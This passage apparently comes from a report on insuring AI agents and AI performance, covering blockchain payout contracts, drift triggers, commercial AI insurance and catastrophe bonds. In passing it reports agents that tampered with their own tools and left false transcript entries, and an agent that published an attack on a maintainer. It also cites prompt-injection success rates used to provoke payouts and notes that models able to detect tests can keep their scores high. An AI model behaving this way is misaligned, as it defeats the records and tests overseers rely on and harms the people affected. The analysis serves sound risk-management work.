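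Some of the false alarms may also be real violations. One ClawsBench rule requires the agent to change strategy after more than three identical calls, and a predicate flagged an agent that had reread a document several times around an edit. The three models labelled the run clean, but the two people counted it as a violation.

The contract pays on any violation the predicate flags, so a false alarm costs the provider as much as a real violation. If 6.7% of clean sessions raised a false alarm and every customer claimed, a reserve of ten payouts would last about 150 sessions even with no real violations. To avoid this, the provider could run the same predicate before each call and block any call it flags. The assistant would then refuse some legitimate requests, but the provider would pay only when the block failed.

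### Running costs

Recording adds less than 20 milliseconds per tool call, or less than 80 with signed checkpoints. With OpenClaw, the checkpoints take 49 milliseconds, about 1.3% of the 3.8 seconds the agent took per call on ClawsBench. In test sessions with 20 file writes, ledger fees were about half a cent or less. Filing a claim cost about 0.5 cents and the verdict 0.2 cents. The verifier took about a third of a second to check a trace with 10,000 records.

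These figures leave out the money tied up in the reserve and the fee an independent verifier would charge, which may be the largest costs.

### What the scheme takes on trust

The scheme works only if the provider installs the recording software unmodified on every path a tool call can take, and if the agent can't interfere with that software. The agents in the Hugging Face incident interfered with their tools. The scheme includes no hardware attestation or outside record, such as a mail gateway's log, to check that these conditions hold.

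The contract also accepts the verifier's verdict without checking it. The verdict closes the case for that session and promise, and the published procedure has no appeal. A bribed verifier could therefore reject every claim, or work with a customer to empty the reserve. A zero-knowledge proof of the verifier's work would remove much of this risk.

Finally, the rules must be objective. Hua and colleagues went through nine reported incidents to see what this requirement excludes. In one, an agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. A trace could contain the article, but no predicate could decide whether it was defamatory. In another, an agent sent a stranger all of its roughly 52 million crypto tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000, after the stranger asked for about $320. A cap on payments would have caught this if the harness had recorded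 the amount.

Shell commands, which an agent types into a general-purpose command line, are harder to cover. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a user's home directory because it had filled in a folder name incorrectly. The trace of such a session would contain the command but not necessarily the list of deleted files. The paper proposes requiring the user's approval for the exact command, but acknowledges that the predicate still can't check what the command did. An unapproved command is then a violation, but a user who approves a command without understanding it has no claim. A provider that wants to insure against deleted files would have to give the agent a separate deletion tool or record changes to the file system.

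### Customers who provoke violations

Hua and colleagues accept claims from customers who provoked the violation with planted instructions, which could be profitable. If the researchers ran each of AgentDojo's 949 combinations of task and attack once per model, their attacks succeeded 28% of the time against GLM-4.7-Flash and 17% against Qwen3-30B-A3B. A customer using such attacks would need four to six sessions on average for each $270 payout, and she would risk no bond because she would file a claim only after an attack had worked. To make this unprofitable, the provider would have to set the payout below the price of those few sessions, which would be too little to compensate anyone for real harm.

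Software companies' bug bounties are similar, but they normally pay once for each flaw. Under this contract, a customer can use the same trick to collect a new payout in every session until the provider fixes the agent or retires the promise, and retiring it also ends the cover for honest customers' new sessions. The contract could exclude violations that the claimant caused, but the verifier would then have to decide who planted the text and why, which isn't an objective question. Limiting the number of payouts per customer and checking customers' identities is more practical, although it gives up some of the openness of a public blockchain.

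### Providers who drain their own reserve

The provider can use the same trick in sessions opened under other names, and ten violations would empty the reserve. The provider can't take money from a claim already in the queue, but nothing would be left for anyone who files later.

Hua and colleagues reply that customers can check the reserve before each session, and that a provider can drain it only once because everyone can see that it is empty, which damages the provider's reputation. Checking the reserve offers limited protection, since the provider can drain it between the start of a session and the claim. The loss of reputation would badly hurt a well-known software company, but an anonymous provider could register again under another name.

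Reputation appears to be worth little in open agent markets. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a protocol for registering and rating agents on blockchains, from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May. The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks it covered. The researchers flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the network, as coordinated fake accounts. After they removed these accounts' reviews, 87% of rated agents on Base, the network where Hua and colleagues tested their contract, had no valid feedback left.

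A contract could also make draining unprofitable by destroying part of each penalty. If the contract destroyed half, a provider that drained its own reserve would lose half of it. But the provider would have to deposit twice as much to offer customers the same payout.

### Insurers that post the stake

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes that a specialised insurer post a stake, which it loses if someone proves that the agent misbehaved. In return, the agent pays a premium and perhaps a deductible, and the insurer gets access to the agent's private logs, for example inside a TEE. A customer takes a claim to the insurer first. If the insurer refuses it, the customer can post a bond, which the insurer must match, and a verifier decides.

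Several insurers can cover one agent. One might test how well the model resists manipulation, and another might check its payment limits. A master insurer relies on their findings and posts the final stake. Hu and Chen present a design with a mathematical model but have not built or tested it.

In the model, an agent behaves honestly if

S + V > G,

where S is its deductible, V is the value of its future business and G is what it gains from misbehaving. Suppose a provider has an accomplice who poses as a customer and can collect $10,000 from the insurer. If the provider can start again under a new name for a few cents, V is close to zero and the deductible has to exceed $10,000. The provider would then be carrying the whole risk itself. The arrangement therefore makes sense mainly when the insurer knows who the provider is, or when the provider has a business it doesn't want to lose.

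The model also assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes. An unreliable and expensive verifier could deter valid claims. Suppose a customer has lost $100, the bond is $100, and the losing side also pays the verifier's $500 fee. With a 30% chance of a wrong verdict, she gains $100 with probability 0.7 and loses $700 with probability 0.3. Her average loss is $140, so she would do better to accept the $100 loss.

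Insurance can make an agent less safe, because the provider no longer pays for the agent's failures. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) concludes that a fully insured provider with no liability of its own would spend as little as possible on safety, and that insured customers may use agents for riskier work. Hu and Chen recognise this problem and suggest deductibles, exclusions and premiums based on past behaviour. They add that frequent model updates and hidden prompt changes make the risk harder to price, so the insurer also needs a way to detect drift.

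### Paying for what a repair leaves behind

Verifiable agent insurance pays a fixed sum regardless of the amount of damage. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) instead describes a scheme that tries to repair the damage and pays for what remains.

Suppose a company lets an agent delete rows in one part of a database, and the agent deletes too many. Software restores the latest snapshot, then measures how many rows are still missing and how long the database was down. A formula set before the deletion converts these numbers into a payment of up to $1,000, backed by a $10,000 bond. The contract also specifies the permitted scope, repair method, evidence and deadlines.

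Payment is "optimistic", meaning that the contract pays a claim unless someone disputes it within a set period. To qualify, a claim needs records that the infrastructure company has signed or that anyone can recompute from public data. If only the agent operator's own software signed the records, the claim goes to arbitration. The prototype's tests with a database, a code repository and a simulated cloud service produced only this weaker kind of record, so none would have qualified for automatic payment.

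In a simulation with artificial faults, the scheme cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% (plus or minus 12.6 percentage points) compared with repair alone. Payments account for only part of this reduction. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payments covered 1,198 units of the difference, and the other 1,332 came from allowing fewer harmful actions. An ordinary escrow service using the same payout rule gave identical results. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the blockchain's contribution is that neither party controls the money or the record of past claims.

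Optimistic payment also needs watchers to dispute false claims. A watcher who disputes a claim wins the claimant's bond if the claim is false and loses her own if it is true. If both bonds are $100 and checking a claim costs $10, she can expect to profit only if she believes there is more than a 55% chance that the claim is false. Reducing the watcher's bond to $25 lowers that threshold to 28%, but also makes frivolous disputes cheaper. In the simulation, the loss was about five times as high when there were no watchers and claimants exaggerated their losses.

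Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $278 in fees for an undisputed claim on Base, whereas Hua and colleagues paid less than a cent for a filing and verdict. Most of the difference comes from the price of computing on the network, which Bindschaedler and colleagues assume to be thousands of times higher than what Hua and colleagues paid. At the lower price, the $278 estimate would fall to around three cents.

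| | Verifiable agent insurance | Bonded Recourse | Insured Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for | A proven breach of a rule | Loss that remains after a repair | Misbehaviour covered by a policy |
| Amount | Fixed | Formula with a cap | Loss, up to the cover |
| Who posts the money | Provider | Operator or a guarantor | Insurer, perhaps with a deductible from the agent |
| Who decides | One trusted verifier | An arbitrator, if there is a dispute or the evidence is weak | The insurer, then a verifier |
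| Tests so far | Three benchmarks and 16 small claims | Simulations and a test network | None |

Bonded Recourse has less basis risk because its payment follows the measured loss, and a customer gains little by provoking damage that the software then repairs. But it excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and harm to reputation. If the email assistant sent the payroll file to a stranger, Bonded Recourse would pay nothing, because no snapshot can undo the leak.

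### Counting violations to detect drift

A drift trigger could fire when proven violations exceed an agreed share of sessions over a quarter. The ledger already holds most of the data this needs, since the provider registers every session and commits to its trace. But the verifier would have to report payouts for lost traces separately.

The share of sessions with proven violations is easy to manipulate. Suppose 60 of 1,000 sessions contained proven violations and the limit is 2%. The provider could open 2,000 empty sessions, at perhaps a cent each, and lower the share from 6% to 2% for about $20. It could also pay customers privately not to file.

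Another weakness of counting claims is that customers file only when they notice a violation and think it worth the trouble. A rise in claims might mean that more people have heard about the payouts. It would be better for an auditor to draw sessions at random from those that independent customers paid for, demand the traces, and run the predicate on each. The result could go into the betting score, with a limit that allows for the predicate's false alarms. The sample would still miss any violation the predicate can't detect, but if the predicate misses a steady share of violations, a tripling of the true rate would roughly triple the detected rate.

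Paying after a set number of violations can make provoking them much more valuable. If the tenth violation triggers a $50,000 payment and eight have already happened, the last two are worth $25,000 each to a customer who would receive the money. Estimating the violation rate from a random sample of sessions makes it harder to trigger a payment this way. To raise the rate from 2% to 6% among 10,000 sessions, customers would have to add more than 400 violating sessions. Dividing the payment among all customers would also reduce each one's gain, unless one customer accounts for most of the business.

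Another way to avoid a sudden jump is to let the penalty grow with the count. Ethereum does this with validators, who deposit ether for the right to confirm transactions. *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* explains that the network slashes a validator for certain violations and later applies a further penalty, which depends on how much stake it has slashed in total over 36 days. eth2book.info's *Part 2* gives this further penalty as

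min(B, 3SB/T),

where B is the validator's stake, S is all the stake slashed in the period and T is the total stake. A validator with 100 ether loses 3 if the network slashes 1% of all stake, 30 if it slashes 10%, and everything if it slashes a third. An agent contract could likewise raise the penalty for each violation as violations accumulate. Ethereum burns the money, though, so nobody collects it by provoking a violation. A contract that paid customers the higher amounts would again reward them for adding violations.

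A provider can also divide its business so that no part reaches the trigger's threshold. If the threshold is ten violations, three subsidiaries with eight each would not set it off. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes adding up the exposure of all companies and agents under common control, and proves that splitting then saves nothing. The proof assumes that the insurer can identify common control, which is difficult when a new identity costs almost nothing.

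Chen also warns against counting failed tool calls as safe. In his tests, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid calls about 36% of the time. An invalid call can't send a forbidden email, so a provider could lower its violation rate by switching to a model that often fails. Chen proposes sending each failure to a person and charging the provider a fee at least as high as the average charge it avoided. In a drift trigger, the auditor could instead exclude sessions with no valid calls from the total and report their number separately.

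## Insurance that pays when measured AI performance falls

Commercial insurers covered AI errors for years before anyone tested agent insurance on a blockchain. Munich Re, a German company best known for insuring other insurers, wrote its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud. It now sells this cover as aiSure. The trigger is usually a rate measured over many decisions, such as the share of fraud a model catches, so it can detect a gradual decline that a rule about single actions would miss.

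### What aiSure guarantees

Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, a white paper from early 2024, describes three kinds of cover:

- Contractual liability cover is for companies that sell AI. The vendor guarantees a level of performance to its customers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee.
- Own-damage cover is for companies that use AI, such as a carmaker whose inspection model lets too many faulty cars through.
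- General liability cover is for lawsuits, for example over a university's use of AI to select students.

Each client's guarantee has its own threshold, and the white paper's example is a fraud model that catches at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic, an insurer that began selling a version of aiSure in February 2026, offers up to €15 million of cover. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting mentions a property valuation within 10% of the sale price, a quality-control system that finds 95% of defects and a fraud detector that catches 98% of fraud. The podcast Data Science Conversations describes a 100% guarantee for detecting faults in solar panels. A single missed fault breaches a 100% guarantee, so it works as a warranty on each decision, and a breach is weak evidence of drift.

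Before it sells a policy, Munich Re examines how the client builds, monitors and updates the model. It then uses past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to fall short, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Premiums are lower for more stable models. Once a Mosaic policy is running, monitoring uses existing data that compare the model's predictions with real outcomes.

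A sale price is a good outcome to use because neither the vendor nor the insurer sets it. Fraud is harder to measure because some frauds are never discovered. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 frauds and the model catches 970, or 97%. If customers report only half of the 30 it missed, the measured rate is 970 out of 985, or 98.5%, and a policy that pays when the rate falls below 98% doesn't pay.

Munich Re names several clients for its aiSure insurance, including MKIII (loan decisions for credit unions), Barker (valuations of luxury goods), BforeAI (predicting which web domains will be used in attacks) and SeismicAI (earthquake warnings). These are narrow prediction tasks, and someone can eventually check most of the answers, for example by comparing a valuation with the sale price. An agent that sends emails and edits files has no comparable result to check against.

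### Whether the measurement alone is enough

According to the white paper, the insurance pays only if the model misses the agreed threshold and damage occurs. aiSure differs from true parametric cover because it pays nothing for a missed threshold alone. In Business Insurance's *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*, Mosaic described its policy as indemnity-based, meaning that it reimburses a loss, but "parametric-like" because it responds automatically when performance crosses the threshold.

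When insurance covers what a vendor owes under its contract, the difference between paying on a measurement and paying for a loss can almost disappear. The Royal Gazette reports that Mosaic's policy reimburses such payments. Suppose a vendor promises to refund $50,000 whenever its fraud detector falls below 98%. If the measured rate is 97%, the vendor owes $50,000 even if the customer lost nothing. That debt is the vendor's loss, so in practice the measurement decides the payment. But if the vendor promises to compensate the customer for its actual losses, someone has to add up the losses from missed frauds. Barker's warranty works this second way, paying the difference when a valuation turns out to be wrong, and Munich Re covers what Barker owes.

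Some triggers are much less objective. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* gives the example of a bank that replaces its property valuers with a model. Munich Re pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. Two valuers can easily disagree about whether a human would have made the same mistake. To make the trigger verifiable, the contract could require three named valuers to price the property without seeing the model's figure, and count an error only if that figure is more than 10% above their highest valuation.

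### What insurers mean by drift

The same page promises cover against "underperformance, unreliability and drift" without defining drift. Prosiegel (2023), in *Insuring AI*, a set of slides by Munich Re's underwriting lead for AI in North America, is more precise. If X is what the model receives and Y is the right answer, the slides distinguish

covariate shift: P(X) → P̃(X), and concept drift: P(Y | X) → P̃(Y | X).

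In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, for instance when a lender starts to receive more applications from self-employed people. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, for instance when applicants who used to repay their loans now default. Both can happen while the model stays the same and answers each application as it did before. Munich Re is therefore insuring against changes in the world as well as behavioural drift.

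Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes how the property company Zillow relied on models that forecast house prices inaccurately, then closed its home-buying business in 2021 and cut 2,000 jobs. The podcast, apparently about the same case, puts the financial loss at more than $300 million and attributes it to a failure to adjust when prices fell.

MKIII's cover for credit unions names data drift and changes in borrowers' behaviour. But according to a Financial Times report summarised in Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*, US mortgage lenders want cover for "excess" defaults caused by a model's errors rather than by a general downturn. In a recession, both kinds of default happen at once. If a model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 6% did, a contract could subtract the rise in default rates at comparable lenders from the three-point gap and count the rest as model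 error. Without a rule like this, the insurer and the lender would be arguing about how many of the defaults the downturn caused.

Armilla, a Canadian company, sells AI liability insurance through the Lloyd's of London market. The policy pays legal costs and damages when a third party sues over an AI tool's failures. Armilla defines drift by its result, as "performance degradation over time", according to Insurance Journal's report on the policy's 2025 launch. A single mistake doesn't trigger a payout, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that Armilla reposted. The insurer must judge that the tool performed below initial expectations, for example if a chatbot's rate of correct information fell from 95% to 85%.

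This is a weaker trigger than a threshold checked against outcomes, because the party that would have to pay decides whether the condition is met. The number of answers checked also matters. With 100 answers before and 100 after, a fall from 95% to 85% is about 2.4 times the sampling error, which is suggestive, but either side could dispute it. With 1,000 answers each, the same fall would be beyond reasonable doubt.

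### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with certification. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls for AI agents. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that an outside auditor checks the vendor every year and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and that the resulting certificate made them insurable.

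The quarterly tests are the part most likely to catch drift, but they leave long gaps. Claude's 2025 routing error lasted 44 days from its start to the end of the fix's rollout. A fault of that length, starting on a random day, has about a 48% chance of being present on the day of a quarterly test.

Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor also chooses the auditor and decides which agent the certificate covers. He compares this to the credit ratings that companies bought for their own debt before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on any certified agent that failed. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. It also takes time to work, since claims may come years after the certificate is issued.

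### A contract with a 2% promise

Suppose a vendor promises that its agent will get at most 2% of decisions wrong. Each month, someone draws 1,000 decisions at random and counts the errors, and the policy pays the customer if there are 31 or more. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of payment is

P(X ≥ 31) = Σ C(1000, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 31 to 1,000,

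where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of 1,000.

At a true rate of 2%, an average sample has 20 errors, and the chance of payment is 1.26%. At 4%, the average is 40 and the chance is 94.2%. The monthly test therefore looks excellent. But a vendor that keeps its promise exactly faces twelve tests a year, and the chance of at least one false payment is

1 − (1 − 0.01265)¹² ≈ 14.2%.

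If each payment is $100,000, false payments alone cost the insurer an average of about $15,000 a year, which it will add to the vendor's premium.

Raising the threshold to 36 errors reduces the yearly chance of a false payment to 0.8%. It lowers the monthly chance of payment at a 4% error rate to 76%, but the chance of a payment within two months is 94%. If the parties can accept a month's delay, 36 is the better threshold.

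A vendor with a 3% error rate has broken its promise, but with a threshold of 31 the policy pays in only about 45% of months. The contract should state that it covers only large breaches.

### Who picks the sample and who labels the errors

These figures assume a random sample and correct labels. Suppose 20% of the agent's decisions are hard, and it gets 1% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 2%. After drift, it gets 16% of the hard ones wrong, which raises the overall rate to 4%. The customer wants the payment, but the vendor doesn't because its premium would rise.

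| What happens | True error rate | Expected rate in the sample | Chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, correct labels | 2% | 2% | 1.3% |
| Random sample, correct labels | 4% | 4% | 94% |
| Vendor picks the sample and makes 10% of it hard cases | 4% | 2.5% | 12% |
| Customer picks the sample and makes half of it hard cases | 2% | 3.5% | 78% |
| Vendor's labeller overlooks a quarter of the errors | 4% | 3% | 45% |
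| Customer's labeller marks 1% of correct decisions as errors | 2% | 2.98% | 44% |

All of this can happen without anyone forging a record. The result in the last row doesn't even require dishonesty, because an honest labeller who marks one correct decision in a hundred as wrong has the same effect. The labeller has to be considerably more accurate than the agent.

To protect the sample from tampering, the vendor could publish a hash commitment to the full list of the month's decisions. A public random number drawn afterwards, such as a lottery result, would then select the 1,000. The vendor could still leave its worst decisions off the list, so the list would need an outside check, for instance against the number of payments a bank processed. To label the sample, the parties could hire two people who don't know which side benefits from an error, and a third to settle disagreements. Mixing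 in some decisions with known answers would show how often the labellers are wrong.

A fair sample can still mislead if the mix of cases changes. If the share of hard cases rises from 20% to 40%, the same agent gets 3% of all decisions wrong, and the chance of payment rises from 1.3% to 45%. A customer could cause this by keeping the easy cases for its own staff. Munich Re's white paper recommends tying the evaluation to one specified task and restricting the inputs. The contract could also weight the results as if hard cases always made up 20% of the total.

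### Basis risk

Even a perfect count of errors can be a poor guide to the damage. Forty errors that cost $5 each would trigger the policy over a loss of $200, while a month with 25 errors would not trigger it, even if one of them sent $2 million to the wrong account. Munich Re's requirement of actual damage prevents payouts for losses that nobody suffered, but it does not help a customer who has a large loss in a month when the error rate stays below the trigger.

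Insurers have already faced this problem with computer failures. Carrier Management (2021) reported that Parametrix, which designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers, was launching parametric cover in Germany for outages at cloud companies. The cover relies on Parametrix's own monitoring of the cloud services, so the company that sells the policy also takes the measurements, whereas US agencies measure hurricanes and earthquakes.

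Whether a policy pays also depends on what its monitor measures. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. A policy that measured only whether a cloud service was available might have paid nothing to an airline whose own check-in computers had crashed. An AI policy has the same weakness if its monitor tests the model through the API while the failure is in the harness, as it was with Claude Code in 2026.

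Insurance for products built on another company's model has a further gap. In a white paper, Munich Re cites Chen and colleagues' work on GPT-4 and warns that such a model can get worse after an update that its users know little about. It proposes that the insurer could then change the threshold, charge more, or pause the policy as soon as it expected or detected a significant decline. A company that bought the policy to protect itself against this kind of drift might therefore lose its cover when the drift begins. Buyers should negotiate a notice period long enough to switch to another model.

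The insurer's caution is understandable. Suppose it sells 100 policies of $1 million each, and each has a 2% chance of paying out in a year. If the failures are independent, it expects to pay $2 million, and the chance of ten or more payouts is less than one in 10,000. But if all 100 insured products use the same model, one bad update could cost it $100 million. Catastrophe bonds are meant to cover losses on that scale.

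### Exclusions and agents

In early 2024, Munich Re wrote that traditional insurance policies seldom excluded AI risks. Less than two years later, Armilla AI (2026) announced that traditional insurers were increasingly excluding or restricting them. Armilla has an interest in this claim because it sells the alternative, but *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, also describes a retreat. General policies that do include AI can have very low limits for it. A broker told the Financial Times that a $5 million technology policy might cap AI losses at $25,000.

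In January 2026, Armilla announced that it had raised its coverage limit to $25 million. It listed losses from "drift, or measurable underperformance" alongside agent failures, such as wrong decisions and improper use of tools. Armilla now describes the policy as covering "all risks", which is broader than the rule reported at its launch, when a single mistake was not enough for a payout. Whether one bad tool call now qualifies would depend on the wording of each contract.

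The Hugging Face attack shows why an accuracy guarantee is poorly suited to agents. The agents did serious harm without missing any accuracy target. Under performance cover like aiSure's, there would have been nothing to measure. A liability policy that names improper tool use could cover the harm if the victim made a claim, but that insurer would need a reliable record of what the agents did.

The AIUC-1 standard has a control for such records. AERF (2026), a draft format for signed receipts, paraphrases it as requiring tamper-evident logs that outsiders can verify, for example through hashing. AERF's own receipts are signed and linked in a hash chain, which would expose later edits but not false entries like those in the Hugging Face transcripts.

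Insurers also have few past claims to learn from. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, AIUC proposed that AI incidents be classified by the source of the failure, such as the model, the data, the configuration or a tool, and that reports state who or what detected each incident and how long detection took. With enough such reports, an insurer could estimate how often new models and changed settings each cause losses, and price the two risks separately.

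### Continuous monitoring

Munich Re argues in a white paper that insurers of generative AI need continuous monitoring and regular updates to their policies, because the underlying models change. An annual review is too slow for this, and even the monthly check in the example lets an agent run for up to a month after it drifts.

The auditor could check continuously without labelling more decisions, by labelling about 33 a day instead of 1,000 at the end of the month. The auditor would keep a running score of the kind used in testing by betting, which stays valid however often anyone looks at it. If the agent's error rate is 4% from the start, a score that tests for a 4% error rate against 2% reaches 100 after 580 to 670 decisions on average, or about three weeks. If the contract pays when the score reaches 100, the chance of a false payment is at most 1% over the contract's whole life, provided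 the auditor never restarts the score. Under the monthly rule, the chance is 14% in a single year.

The main cost of checking the agent's decisions is people's time. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, and a labeller earning $40 an hour needs three minutes for each. Labelling 1,000 costs $2,000, and labelling all of them costs $20,000. A rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% adds 200 errors a month. If each error costs $50, the drift costs $10,000 a month, which justifies paying for the sample but not for the full check. Software could still scan every decision cheaply and alert the vendor, as long as the insurance payout depended only on the labelled sample.

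Munich Re concedes that testing a representative sample may be difficult in medicine, insurance and law, where the data are sensitive or proprietary. It suggests using human feedback or equivalent test data instead. Feedback costs little to collect, but people choose whether to give it, and customers with a complaint are more likely to do so. Equivalent test data, like any test set, may not resemble the real work. For sensitive decisions, it would be better to have a few labellers review the sample on the customer's premises and send the insurer only the counts.

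Monitoring also gives companies a reason to record less. An insurer can use a detailed log to refuse a claim or raise the premium, and the other side can use it in a lawsuit. Counting every sampled decision with a missing record as an error would discourage companies from withholding records, but it would also penalize honest vendors for accidental losses. If a vendor's agent errs in exactly 2% of decisions and its server loses 1.1% of the records, the policy would pay in about half of all months. If the contract forgave five missing records in each sample, a dishonest vendor would withhold the records of five errors every month. At a true error rate of 4%, this would lower the chance of payment from 94% to 76%.

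## Catastrophe bonds for AI and their payout triggers

A bad update to a widely used model can cause thousands of insurance claims at once, as a hurricane can. Since the 1990s, insurers have used catastrophe bonds to pass part of the risk of hurricanes and similar disasters to investors.

The party that wants cover, called the sponsor, usually sets up a separate company to sell the bond. This company keeps the investors' money in safe assets and pays them the interest, along with a regular premium from the sponsor. If the agreed event occurs before the bond matures, the company releases some or all of the money to the sponsor, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise, the investors get their money back.

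Setting the money aside at the start means the sponsor can rely on being paid, but it also makes the cover expensive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) puts catastrophe bonds' share of the cyber insurance market at about 0.5%.

### Four kinds of trigger

A bond with an indemnity trigger pays according to the sponsor's own losses, while one with a parametric trigger pays according to a measurement such as air pressure. With a modelled-loss trigger, the parties feed data about a storm into an agreed computer model, which estimates the damage to a fixed list of properties. An industry-index trigger uses an estimate of all insurers' losses. Allianz chose this kind for a bond that gives it €250 million of cover against European windstorms from 2024 to 2026.

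| Trigger | Speed | Basis risk | What the parties may dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | Months or years | Lowest | Which losses count, and whether the sponsor settled claims too generously |
| Industry index | Weeks to months | Moderate, since the sponsor's share of the losses may be unusual | Little, if an outside firm makes the estimate |
| Modelled loss | Weeks | Moderate, since the model may be wrong | The data that go into the model |
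| Parametric | Days | Usually the highest | Very little |

### Jamaica's bond and two hurricanes

In May 2024 the World Bank issued a $150 million bond to insure Jamaica's government for four hurricane seasons. According to Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024*, investors could expect to lose 1.5% of their money a year on average, and were paid 7% a year on top of interest. The trigger divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own air pressure threshold. The bond pays out if a storm passes through a box while the storm's central pressure is at or below that box's threshold. Lower pressure generally means stronger wind. The smallest payout is 30% of the $150 million, and the amount rises as the pressure falls.

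Hurricane Beryl brushed Jamaica's south coast in July 2024. The prime minister declared the island a disaster area, Insurance Journal reports, but the country's catastrophe bond paid nothing. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* puts the thresholds for the two boxes the storm crossed at 950 and 940 millibars, while Beryl's pressure was 959 or higher. The next closest box had a threshold of 960, so Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had entered it at 959. These threshold figures come from people in the market, not from the World Bank.

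Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) quotes a report, written for a group of climate-vulnerable countries, that argued the bond's rigid payout conditions protected investors at Jamaica's expense. A World Bank director replied that a bond that pays more often is less attractive to investors. Jamaica had separate cover from a Caribbean insurance fund, which Artemis expected to pay after Hurricane Beryl.

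Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025 with a pressure of 892 millibars. The bond paid out in full for any storm below 900 millibars in any box, according to Artemis' *Hurricane Melissa crosses Jamaica cat bond parametric boxes at 892mb*. Payouts from several boxes could also add up, so the bond might have paid in full without that rule. The modelling company AIR Worldwide checked the storm's pressure and path against the bond's terms using data from the US National Hurricane Center, and reached its finding nine days after landfall. The World Bank (2025) announced a full payout. Artemis explains that the results for some older bonds depended on final storm data, which took weeks or months to arrive, and that revisions could change those results.

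Jamaica's finance minister accepted that Hurricane Beryl had not met the bond's terms, so the trigger was verifiable both when the bond paid out and when it didn't. The trigger also had basis risk, meaning that payouts might not match losses, but that is a separate problem from whether it could be verified.

The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes the replacement, a $200 million bond issued in May 2026. The estimated chance of a payout in a given year is 3.86%, compared with 2.34% for the previous bond, and the expected loss is 2.48%. Investors nevertheless accepted slightly less than before, 6.75% a year above interest. The trigger may be easier to meet than before, but the World Bank also changed modelling companies, and the new one may have estimated the risk differently.

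### Reti and Weil's proposal

In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), published in January, Reti and Weil propose that AI developers sponsor bonds against extreme harm, such as an AI-run cyberattack that severely damages a power grid. They consider three triggers:

- A court awards damages against the developer. This is likely to be accurate, but victims could wait years.
- A measurable event occurs, such as an AI autonomously gaining access to resources above a threshold. This is fast, but the event may be a poor sign of a catastrophe.
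- Losses attributed to AI across the whole industry pass a set amount. Nobody then has to decide which company caused the losses, but a careful developer may bear part of the cost of a careless one's failures.

The industry-wide trigger still requires someone to decide which losses AI caused. A hurricane index can include all storm claims in the affected area, but investigators may disagree about whether an AI or a person planned a cyberattack.

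Reti and Weil suggest that an early design could move the money into escrow when a technical signal occurs, then pay it out once a court confirms liability. The money is already held securely, so the main benefit of escrow is that investors can't take it back when the bond matures. If an attack happens in the last month of a three-year bond, the money would still be available after a five-year lawsuit, though victims would have to wait for the court's decision.

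Requiring both a drift signal and a court finding of liability protects investors from false alarms, since a mistaken signal only delays the return of their money. It would also prevent a developer from collecting by deliberately letting an agent cross the threshold when no one was harmed. But the bond would fail to pay out in more real disasters. If the signal detects 70% of covered disasters and a court confirms liability in 80% of those, the bond pays out in only 56% of covered disasters.

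Many lawsuits end in a settlement, so a bond that pays out only after a court judgment would give nothing to a developer that settles. But if settlements also trigger a payout, the developer can be generous to the victims at the investors' expense. The contract could have a neutral arbitrator decide whether a settlement is reasonable before any money leaves escrow.

None of these triggers detects drift before it does serious harm, but another part of the proposal could. Reti and Weil want each developer's premium to include a surcharge based on an independent Catastrophic Risk Index, built from safety tests and audits. If auditors repeated the same tests every quarter and a fixed rule converted the scores into the surcharge, a drop in scores would immediately raise the developer's premium. On $100 million of cover, one extra percentage point costs $1 million a year. A false alarm would therefore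 be much cheaper than a mistaken payout. However, models that can detect the tests could still keep their scores high.

### What $50 million a year would buy

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. They add a risk premium of four to six times that loss:

annual payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

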